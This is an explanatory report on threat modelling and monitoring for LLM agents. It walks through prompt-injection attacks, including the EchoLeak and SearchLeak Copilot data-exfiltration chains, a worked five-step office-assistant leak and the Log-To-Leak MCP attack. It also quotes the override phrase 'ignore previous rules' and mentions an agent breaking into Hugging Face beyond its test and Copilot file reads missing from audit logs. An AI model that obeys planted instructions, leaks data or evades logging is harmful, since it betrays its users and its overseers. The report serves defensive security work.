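# Threat Modelling and Monitoring for LLM Agents

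## How LLM agents are exploited and how a threat model is drawn up

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. The tools might read a file, send an email or fetch a web page. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office mail. An agent has the permissions of the person or company it serves, but it also reads text from people who lack those permissions. Most security problems with agents come from this combination. Threat modelling means working out in advance who could turn a system against its owners, how, and for what purpose. Monitoring means watching the running system for signs of such an attack.

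### The loop and its credentials

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a useful example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works internally. The software builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". The software carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

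A model's context is the text it receives at each step, and it usually grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, and a follow-up message from the user is sent with the earlier messages and tool results, so a sentence that came from a web page at the third call is normally still in the context at the thirtieth. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

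The model in an LLM agent can act on files and networks only by emitting text requests, which the surrounding software carries out or refuses. This gives defenders a fixed place to check, block and record requests, though coverage can be incomplete. For example, Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to enforce their own limits.

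Tool calls also need credentials, and these are often powerful. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of software frameworks for building agents, reports that an agent's application may hold credentials such as a payment key, a mailbox, a customer database token and an infrastructure credential. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, can read the emails and files that the signed-in employee can read. A file store that checks only the employee's rights would therefore accept the agent's request for any of those files, whatever prompted the request.

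### Text that acts as a command

Most software distinguishes commands from data. Attackers used to type SQL database commands into web forms, and websites that handled this distinction carelessly would run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the contents of a field as a command.

Language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs. The model receives the developer's scoring instruction and the CV as one run of text, so a candidate who hides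 a line in the CV telling the model to approve it may well be approved.

Developers also try to separate trusted from untrusted text by labelling outside text as information only, putting separators between the parts of the prompt, and training models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the separators are also text, and as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, the model still processes everything as a single sequence in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text. David C thinks the problem may never have a complete fix. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security, is a little more hopeful. In an interview with Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, he mentioned research on models that could better tell instructions from data. On either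 view, anyone deploying an agent now still faces the risk.

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) uses the standard division into direct and indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into a message to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in content that the model later retrieves, such as an email, a web page, a document or the output of a tool. An indirect attacker needs no account or access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection. In 27 of the 37, the attackers disguise the planted text, for instance by burying it in a long log file or drawing it into an image too faintly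 for people to see.

David C argues that engineers should treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a kind of code injection. A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on his behalf. Security engineers knew this pattern well before language models, and they can fix it in conventional programs. David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable", so that fix is unavailable and designers have to plan for the damage instead. His rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

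Blocking an agent from reading outsiders' text would end the problem, but it would also remove most of the agent's usefulness. *APEX* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions at the moment of execution, gives the example of summarising a web page, where the summary has to depend on the page. Some tasks also require the agent to decide its next step from what it reads, as when it follows a project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks like these, AgentPI, and tested eight defences on it. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. They found that many defences had looked good on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed outside text, which the tasks in those benchmarks rarely required.

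### Drawing up the model

The example here is an office assistant that reads an employee's email, searches the company's files and fetches web pages. A threat model for it can begin with the assets, meaning whatever the owner would mind losing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a full threat model with two kinds of asset, the integrity of consequential actions (payments, messages, changes to files) and the confidentiality of all data within the agent's reach. For the office assistant, that data is the mailbox and the file store. The assistant cannot pay anyone or delete anything, but its web requests are consequential because they can carry data out.

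The next step is to list the entry points, which are all the channels through which text gets into the context. *Adaptive Evaluation* treats the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as trusted. It does the same for the user's own messages, but notes that this can be wrong. Retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, emails, saved memory and the output of other agents all count as untrusted. Other work is less strict about a company's own document stores. Wang and colleagues label them partially trusted and note that most papers treat them as trusted. The office assistant is a good argument for the stricter approach, because any stranger with the address can write to its mailbox, even though the mailbox sits on the company's servers behind the company's login. The label has to depend on who wrote the text, which can't be reliably judged from where it is stored.

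A trust boundary is a place where text or authority passes between parties who trust each other to different degrees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, puts one boundary where outside content enters the context and another where the model's output reaches anything that can execute it. At the second boundary, it treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation every time. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* draws the line in nearly the same place, with the tools and the agent's software inside the boundary and the model outside. *SoK* also lists the model's weights among the components that the whole system's security rests on. This is consistent with distrusting the model's output, because an attacker who altered the weights could compromise the whole system, but even intact weights will still produce a harmful tool call when the text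 in the context is bad enough.

*GreyZone* (2026) adds a boundary between members of a group workspace, which no diagram of servers will show. An agent may read private information to help one authorised member, but must not then disclose it to another participant. The software and the file are the same in both cases, but the person asking has different authority.

Then the actors. Three sources of harm need separate treatment, because they leave different traces.

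Nearly all the research focuses on the outsider who plants text for the agent to read. The standard description gives this attacker control over content but not code. *Adaptive Evaluation* also assumes that the attacker knows the defences and can keep adjusting the text until it gets past them, which is the right assumption for judging a monitor. A monitor should look for outside text that arrives shortly before an action the user's request does not explain.

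A user can misuse an agent without any injection. Many threat models leave out such users. *APEX*, for example, assumes that the user's task can be trusted. But an employee can ask an assistant for files out of curiosity or malice, and the audit log may not record it. According to *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let users access sensitive files without leaving a record in the audit log, and Microsoft patched it without notifying customers. The entry's text is an AI-generated summary, so its details may not be accurate. When the log works, the evidence of misuse is in the user's own messages.

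An agent can also overstep its limits with no attacker present. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, notes that blocking particular acts becomes very hard once an application is allowed to run arbitrary commands. An agent without permission to read a file might still write a script that reads it. This concern became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In such a case, an investigator will find no planted instruction or malicious request in the record, and has to compare what the agent did with what its task allowed.

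A threat model meant for monitoring also needs a column for the event that each attack should leave in the logs. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output as well as every tool call, and deciding beforehand what normal operation looks like. He also suggests watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. If an attack on the list would leave no event in any log, the designers have found a gap in their monitoring.

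Several public frameworks help analysts list threats. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a top ten of risks for LLM applications, with prompt injection first (LLM01), and a separate list for agents. Both lists are useful for checking that an analysis hasn't missed a common risk. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and gives each a stable identifier, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection, so that different teams can use the same name for the same event. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, and the analyst looks for threats within each layer and between layers.

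### An office assistant in five steps

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and deal with anything about suppliers. One message, from an outsider posing as a supplier, includes planted instructions. A complete log of the session would contain five tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | What enters the context | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the inbox | Senders and subject lines | The employee's identity and the original request |
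| 2 | Open the poisoned message | The outsider's text, instructions included | The message, its sender, and the fact that the sender is external |
| 3 | Search company files for contracts | Names of matching files | The search terms |
| 4 | Read a supplier contract | The contract's text | The file and its level of confidentiality |
| 5 | Fetch a web page whose address contains text from the contract | Whatever the outsider's server returns | The full address, the destination and the amount of data sent |

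The attack succeeds at step 2 and the loss happens at step 5. In between, the assistant does only what the employee could have done. If the file store checks at step 4 whether this employee may read this contract, it correctly allows the access. Even step 5 uses the web tool for its normal purpose, which is to request an address.

A harmless session can involve the same tool calls in the same order. For example, a real supplier emails to ask whether the delivery terms still match those on its website, and the assistant finds the contract, reads it and fetches the supplier's page. The two sessions differ in who wrote the message, where the request went and what the web address contained, but a reviewer can see those differences only if they were logged. The attack also produced no failed calls, because the outside attacker got the wording right, perhaps after practising on a copy of the product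 elsewhere.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of this pattern in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025, after analysing Copilot's behaviour for about three months, and reported it privately to Microsoft. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

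*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flow of data in an attack on Copilot. An attacker with no account at the target company sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant, bringing the email into its context along with internal documents. The email's instructions lead Copilot to write an answer containing an image link with confidential data in its address. The employee's chat window loads the image automatically, and the request carries the data to the attacker's server through a Microsoft service that the window was allowed to contact. The attack got past three safeguards: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) for images.

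Reports called EchoLeak "zero-click" because victims did not have to open the email or click on anything, but they still had to use Copilot for the attack to work. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains how an attacker could make Copilot likely to retrieve the email by writing about something employees regularly look up, such as onboarding or leave of absence.

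EchoLeak differs from the office assistant example in the first and last of its five steps. Copilot's routine search brought in the suspicious message, without a separate decision to open it. The chat window then made the outbound request as it displayed the answer, so a log of the agent's tool calls alone would probably have had no entry for the leak. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, which hid the source of the problem from the employee. Reddy and Gujral classify that instruction under failures of logging and monitoring in their table matching each stage of the attack to standard security categories.

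Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, that further problems were found in May, and that five months was very long for a fix of this sort. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Aim Security and Microsoft both published on 11 June.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Microsoft told Goldman that customers were unaffected. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call it the first prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. The system was in production, but the only people known to have taken data from it were the researchers demonstrating the flaw. The technique was not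 new either. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and an example of his "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Microsoft's assurance also depends on how complete its records are, because the attack was designed to leave victims with nothing to report.

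The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in Copilot with a similar pattern, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. This attack required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched the victim's data and put what it found into an image address, and a permitted Microsoft service, this time Bing, passed the request on to the attacker. The attack could reach whatever the signed-in user could. Microsoft has fixed this chain too, and says it has no evidence of malicious use.

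### Where a defender can take hold

Proposals for monitoring agents differ mainly in which part of such a session they focus on. One is to authorise and record every action as a privileged transaction, so that each of the assistant's five steps has an identity and a permission attached. Another is to guard outbound calls at the fifth step, on the reasoning that stolen text does no harm until it is sent out. Limits on the agent's access and memory aim to keep the contract out of the agent's reach, or to clear the planted message from the context before it can have any effect. Decoys would put a fake contract that no legitimate task has a reason to open among the search results at step 3. If no single step looks wrong, a second model can read the whole session in order and judge whether the actions still serve what the employee asked for.

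## Treating every agent action as a privileged transaction

Large companies use privileged access management to control the risk from employees, such as database administrators, who could do serious damage with their normal permissions. An administrator logs in as a named person, receives extra rights for a particular job, sometimes needs a colleague's approval, and works in a recorded session. With database auditing, the database engine itself also records who ran which command on which data. Applying these controls to an LLM agent makes every tool call a privileged transaction that is tied to an identity, needs authorisation at the moment of the request, and leaves a permanent record.

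The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. A classifier for planted instructions has to handle every wording an attacker might try, while a permission check looks only at who is requesting which action on which data. Ordinary code can make that check and give the same answer every time, which a language model can't guarantee. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can still exploit the 1% of cases in which a model that is 99% reliable fails to refuse unauthorised access. The same checks also apply to a prying employee and to an agent that oversteps its task, and when they fail, the company still has a record to investigate.

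Many of the controls this requires already exist. Okta, which sells identity software, argues in *AI agents are not service accounts* that session recording, audit trails and temporary access carry over to agents, and that companies mainly need to change how they represent an agent's identity.

### Whose authority the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent to company systems is a service account, a standing login for software. Cockroach Labs, a database company, says that when ten agents share one account, the audit log cannot show which agent touched which data, and changing the password means coordinating all ten. The account also tends to have far broader access than any one employee, because nobody took the time to narrow it.

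*AI Agents Security*, a post on software design, proposes treating the agent as an outsider with exactly the rights of the user it serves, even if the company built it. A shop's agent could then read the current customer's invoices and no one else's. If the customer persuades the agent to request another customer's orders, the shop's software refuses, just as it would if the customer edited the account number in a web address. The post concludes that the agent can't do any damage the user couldn't do alone.

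Commenters on the post objected that an agent that reads product reviews can pick up instructions from another customer and then spend the user's money with the user's own valid permissions. The post's author replied that this endangers the user but not the shop's systems, much as a bank is not at fault when a swindler persuades a customer to buy gift cards. That distinction is fair for a shop, but it fails for the office assistant because its user is an employee who has access to the company's secrets, and anyone who hijacks the assistant gets that access too.

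A narrower grant helps. The agent has its own identity, and a login service issues it a credential that names both the agent and the employee and covers one task. Its permissions are then

$$P = U \cap A \cap T$$

where $U$ is everything the employee may do, $A$ is everything this kind of agent may do for anyone, and $T$ is what the current task needs. Administrators can write down $U$ and $A$ in advance. In the office example, $U$ might include the payroll files, $A$ would exclude them for every assistant, and $T$ would cover the morning's mail and the supplier folder.

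$T$ is the hard part. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Once the task is known, the right policy is easy to state. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, and may touch nothing else. But if the user then asks for a summary of the issue, someone or something has to work out a new policy while untrusted text is already in the context. Clearing the context first is safe but throws away useful work. The instruction "deal with anything about suppliers" is much vaguer than a request about one numbered issue, so a policy broad enough for the assistant to do its job would probably also permit most of what the attacker wants.

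Credentials should also expire quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in the Salesloft Drift breach, access tokens stayed active for months after the work they were issued for had ended, and attackers compromised more than 700 organisations. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it does little against a hijacked session, since the assistant's five calls could all finish within a minute.

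### Checking each call

Christodorescu and colleagues apply an old rule called complete mediation, under which the system checks every request against the policy and never relies on an earlier approval. The rule matters for agents because the risk of an action can change within a session. At step 1 the office assistant has read nothing sensitive, so a web request is harmless. By step 5 it has an outsider's email and a confidential contract in its context, and the same web tool can leak the contract. A check based only on the agent's identity and the tool's name would treat both requests the same way. To be useful, it must also consider the arguments, the destination and the sensitivity of what the agent has read so far.

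Oracle engineers built a prototype along these lines, the Intent Authorization Engine, described in Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model*. It sits in front of the agent's tools, compares each action with the user's original intent and with company policy, and logs every decision. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a blunter control, in which the system removes some of the agent's capabilities when a declared event occurs during a task and restores them only in a newly authorised task. If reading a confidential contract were such an event and web access the capability removed, the office assistant could not have leaked the contract at step 5. It also could not have checked a real supplier's website after reading the contract, so the added safety would make the assistant less useful.

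The check also has to happen at a level where it is clear what an action does. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that rules about individual clicks make little sense. They describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the resulting web requests, where a purchase or deletion is recognisable whatever clicks led to it.

A person can decide whether to allow actions with serious consequences. Cloudflare wants to keep these approvals rare, because people who must approve every step get tired and click without reading. If the model writes the approval request, the attacker's text may influence the wording, so the surrounding software should fill in the destination, the data and the origin of the request from its own records. Even then, an employee who sees a plausible supplier's name may well approve the call at step 5.

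None of these checks removes the basic objection that an exploited agent makes properly authenticated calls, such as reading the contract at step 4. Authorisation can reduce the harmful actions available to an attacker, but the defender depends on the record for those that remain.

### What the record should contain

A useful record must let an investigator who was not present reconstruct the decision. The table shows an invented record for step 5 of the office-assistant attack, the web request that leaks the contract.

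| Field | Value at step 5 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 6 October 2026, 09:14:32 UTC; record 5 | Puts events in order and exposes gaps |
| User | Employee 2841, purchasing | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent | Office assistant, instance 17 | Which of many agents acted |
| Session ID | 7f3a | Joins this record to other logs |
| Parent ID | Model response 5 in the same session | What requested the call |
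| Model version | Exact model release, plus versions of the system prompt and tool list | Allows a rerun under similar conditions |
| Sources in context | Employee's request; inbox listing; message 118 (external sender); file search results; contract 52 (internal) | Who wrote the text the model had read |
| Tool and arguments | Fetch page; address of 412 characters, masked, with fingerprint and a link to the full copy | What the agent asked for |
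| Data sensitivity | Confidential; address contains text from contract 52 | What was at stake |
| Destination | A web host that the company has never contacted before | Where the data went |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed under rule 12, policy version 31; no approval required | Which rule let it through |
| Result | Page returned; 640 bytes sent, 310 received | Whether the call succeeded |

The sources field best distinguishes this session from a harmless one because it lists an external sender alongside a confidential file. But it shows only which texts were in the context, so an investigator still has to infer which of them led the model to make the call.

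The session ID connects this record to related entries in other logs. The assistant's software generates the ID when the employee's request arrives and attaches it to everything that follows. The model log holds the full prompt and the model's request for the page under 7f3a, and the tool log holds the record above. The company's web proxy, a server that relays outgoing traffic, logs the destination, the time and the number of bytes. The software passes the ID to the proxy in a header, which the proxy removes before forwarding the request. An analyst who notices a strange host in the proxy log can search for 7f3a and find the poisoned email. Without the ID, the analyst would have to match entries by time, which becomes guesswork when thousands of sessions run at once.

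EchoLeak would have broken this chain, because the outbound request came from the chat window and the proxy would probably have recorded it as ordinary browser traffic with no session ID. The software that displays an agent's answers therefore needs to log what it loads under the same session ID as the agent's calls.

Companies also need common names for these fields, or they will have to translate each product's logs separately. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, is writing naming conventions for generative AI. It represents a session as a trace made up of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 covered MCP, and 1.40 added a span for retrieval. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved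 this work to its own repository in June 2026, and that it still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August.

Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the field that names the model's supplier, so a detection rule written for the old name would silently match nothing in newer logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies that existing software should keep producing the older version by default and offer the newest as an option. Two products in one company may therefore use different names for some time. None of the changes Greptime lists from 1.37 to 1.41 adds a field for an authorisation decision or for data sensitivity, so companies will probably have to define those fields themselves.

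### Matching records to attacks

A list of attacks makes it easier to decide what to log. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen categories of threat, taken from a forthcoming technical reference developed in Singapore, and divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer. For each attack method, the paper names the stages where the method appears and the evidence to record there, which it calls monitoring artifacts. The approach is based on endpoint detection and response, the established practice of watching company computers continuously on the assumption that some attacks will get through.

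The table below gives a selection. Its last column applies the framework to the office assistant.

| Attack | Artifacts to record | What the office-assistant log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a retrieved document | Document ID, search rank, content fingerprint, author and age | An external sender at step 2 |
| Instructions in a tool's output | Field types and lengths; whether data reads like an instruction; position in the prompt | An email containing requests, as most business emails do |
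| False entries in the agent's memory | Every change to memory, with its author | Nothing, unless the assistant saved notes |
| Retrieval beyond the user's rights | User, query, document and access decision | Nothing wrong, since the employee may read the contract |
| Misuse of an overpowered tool | Unusual arguments; a low-privilege user behind a high-privilege call | An unusually long web address at step 5 |
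| Action without human review | Approval status; time until someone reverses the action | No approval, because the policy required none |

Only two of the six rows, the external sender and the long address, are much use to an analyst, and harmless sessions often contain one or the other. The two are more informative together, which is a good reason to keep all the records under one session ID.

Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring but report no experiments, so their framework has no measured detection rates. Some of the artifacts look fragile. Searching for phrases such as "ignore previous rules" will catch careless attackers, but others will reword their instructions. A record of who wrote each text should hold up better, because rewording an email does not change its sender. Zhang and colleagues accept that legitimate complex instructions can be indistinguishable from malicious ones.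 They also acknowledge that having a model inspect every text slows the application down, and suggest running fast fixed rules first and using the model only for doubtful cases.

Two of their measures test the controls themselves. One is the share of high-impact actions that ran without explicit approval, which should be zero wherever policy requires approval. The other is the time between an action and its reversal. If people keep reversing an agent's actions moments after it takes them, the automation is misfiring or someone is exploiting it.

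The framework assumes that the company can see inside the application. Customers of a closed product often can't, and Zhang and colleagues ask cloud providers to offer interfaces that expose enough for an audit. Until providers do, a customer of an assistant like Copilot depends on whatever records the supplier chooses to provide.

### Protecting the log

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence, and a hash chain makes such editing detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, in such a way that changing a single character gives a completely different result and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

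$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the $n$th record, $h_n$ is its fingerprint, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two texts end to end. If an intruder changes the destination in record 5, recalculating $h_5$ gives a different value from the stored one. If the intruder also replaces $h_5$, then $h_6$ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate every fingerprint from record 5 onward, or simply delete the last few records, and the chain would still look sound. The usual remedy is to copy the latest fingerprint every minute or so to a separate system with different administrators. The intruder can then rewrite only the records added since the last copy without being detected. A chain also cannot show whether a record is accurate or whether the software failed to write one. To find missing records, Zhang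 and colleagues suggest comparing the events the application sent with the events the monitoring system received.

The agent should not be able to write to its own log. Christodorescu and colleagues state the general principle that untrusted parts of a system must not be able to alter the parts that enforce its security, and the log should count as one of the enforcing parts. The software that carries out the tool calls can write the records, since it already handles each call. An agent that can run commands may be able to edit a log file on the same machine. The log should therefore be on another machine, written with a credential that the agent never holds and that allows adding records but not changing them.

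Letting an agent read the log is also dangerous. The log contains the attacker's email, so an agent that reviews yesterday's log brings the planted instructions back into its context, perhaps in a session with greater privileges. The log also contains other employees' data and may show which calls raised an alert. A company that wants a model to analyse its logs can use a separate model that has no tools for sending data out.

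An agent can also leak data through a tool presented as a logger. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who runs an outside MCP server that a user or company has connected to the agent. The attacker's description of a tool on that server leads the agent to make one extra call after its real work, supposedly for logging, which hands over the user's request and the resulting answer. In tests on several widely used models and services, the attack succeeded in most runs. The agent usually still completed the user's task, so the user's satisfaction with the result is not evidence that the session was safe. Many attacks still worked against the defences that Hu and colleagues tested, and a detector of planted instructions also flagged most of the harmless tool descriptions.

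Hu and colleagues recommend that the host (the software running the agent) authorise such secondary calls. If the host also writes the log, an agent never needs to call a logging tool, and the company can refuse any call to one. Attackers could give the tool another name, so the check should be whether the current task needs that server.

### When the record is missing

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives a first-hand account of the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log, mentioned earlier as an entry in the OECD's incident database. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, was testing a product on 4 July 2025 when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing it. He could reliably reproduce this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have read confidential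 files this way without leaving a record of which ones. Because Korman had found the gap by accident, he thought many customers' logs were probably already incomplete.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" but gave it no public vulnerability number, saying that customers did not have to do anything. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier. The known failure was an omission, so the headline of heise online's *AI assistant*, which claims that Copilot "falsified" the logs, is too strong. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes repeating the test after the fix and finding that the record listed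 the files Copilot had consulted.

When Copilot reads a file, Microsoft by design records a Copilot interaction instead of the normal entry for a user opening a file. When the interaction record omitted the file's name, there was therefore no normal entry to identify the file. A hash chain over this log would still have verified despite the omission. If the assistant and the file store had kept independent records, the two would not have matched, and a simple comparison could have raised an alert.

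A second gap concerned changes to the agents themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative action that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log in August and September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the logging of its conversations and published the result. An anonymous visitor could then have extracted the agent's data, and neither the changes nor the conversation would have appeared in the logs. Datadog confirmed in October that all four events were being logged, but in November two of them had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

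Documentation is therefore weak evidence that a log is complete. Both discoveries came from performing a known action and then looking for its record, which any customer can do. The test needs repeating, since Datadog found failures in its second round that had apparently been fixed after the first. Testers also need to allow for entries that arrive late, so Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that a record was missing.

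### Secrets, retention and the law

A thorough log gathers in one place much of what an attacker would want to steal. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that if a general audit log contained employees' conversations with Copilot, a thief with one administrator's account could collect company secrets from it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent application that books a flight correctly while its monitoring system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

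Redaction, which means masking sensitive values before storage, can remove evidence. At step 5 of the office example, the web address is both the stolen secret and the proof of the theft. The software can mostly avoid this problem by checking whether the address contains text from a confidential file before masking it. It then records the result, masks the address in the main log and puts an encrypted full copy in a restricted store. A fingerprint of the address lets analysts spot the same one in other sessions. The fingerprint should use a secret key, because otherwise anyone could fingerprint every possible card number and look for a match. Zhang and colleagues also recommend tracking the share of sensitive fields the system masks, and logging who reads the logs.

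Fuller records also create legal exposure. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave as saying that once a record shows Copilot accessed a file for a user, the opposing side in a lawsuit could demand that file as potentially relevant, even if Copilot accessed it only briefly during a search.

This makes a short retention period attractive, but investigations can start late. When EchoLeak became public, a customer checking whether anyone had exploited the flaw since its discovery would have needed five months of logs. Keeping the main log for a year and the encrypted full copies for less time would be a reasonable compromise, though an investigator who starts after the copies are deleted will have to work from masked fields.

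Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep theirs as part of the documentation required by financial services law. Article 26(6), as the appliedAI Institute summarises it, sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Microsoft keeps audit logs of non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days under its pay-as-you-go plan, which is slightly less than six months, so a company covered by the Act would have to arrange to keep them longer.

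These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. A tool that scores job applicants' CVs would probably count as high-risk because employment is one of the listed fields, but an assistant that only sorts mail and looks up contracts probably would not.

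## Logging, flagging and blocking outbound calls

An outbound call is any action that can carry data out of the organisation, including making a web request, sending an email or loading an image. In the office-assistant attack, blocking the web request at step 5 would prevent the loss.

The case for guarding outbound calls is that data can leave by only a limited number of routes, while an attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction until one version works. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a blog post on detecting such leaks, argues that a company can list the few image hosts and chart services its agent needs and question calls to any other destination.

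In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how the wording of instructions planted on web pages affected whether an agent sent a dummy secret to the wrong server. GPT-4o never obeyed ten bluntly worded kinds of attack, but it leaked the secret in 40% of trials when the instructions presented the same leak as a routine technical step. A destination allowlist blocks all of these attacks, whatever their wording, because it checks only where the request is going.

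According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), classifiers that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble social engineering. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

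Screening incoming text still has some value. Rahman and Kim had a second model look only for instructions to disclose a secret, and it flagged all 80 of the reworded pages it saw and none of the clean ones. They treat this result as an upper bound because they had told the model what kind of attack to expect. A check on outbound calls can still work when the screening fails.

### The ways out

The table lists the main channels. The tool runner is the software, usually on a server, that carries out the agent's tool calls.

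| Channel | What sends the data | Where a company can log it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page fetched by a tool | The tool runner | Tool runner; company web proxy |
| Image or link in an answer | The user's browser or app | Sensor on the user's computer; web proxy; the browser's own policy reports |
| Link preview in a chat | The messaging app or its servers | The software that posts the agent's message |
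| Email | The mail server | Mail server; tool runner |
| Code commit | The version-control program | Code-hosting service; tool runner |
| Third-party tool server | The software running the agent | That software, which sees the arguments but not what the server does with them |
| Name lookup | The operating system | Company name server; sensor on the computer |

Some outbound calls are easy to overlook. Many messaging apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, and the security company PromptArmor warns that this makes the same kind of request as a click, without anyone clicking. Willison (2024) passes on the advice that software posting to Slack can turn previews off. Email sent inside a company can also trigger an outbound call. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening such an email could load an external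 image, and the request for that image could leak data.

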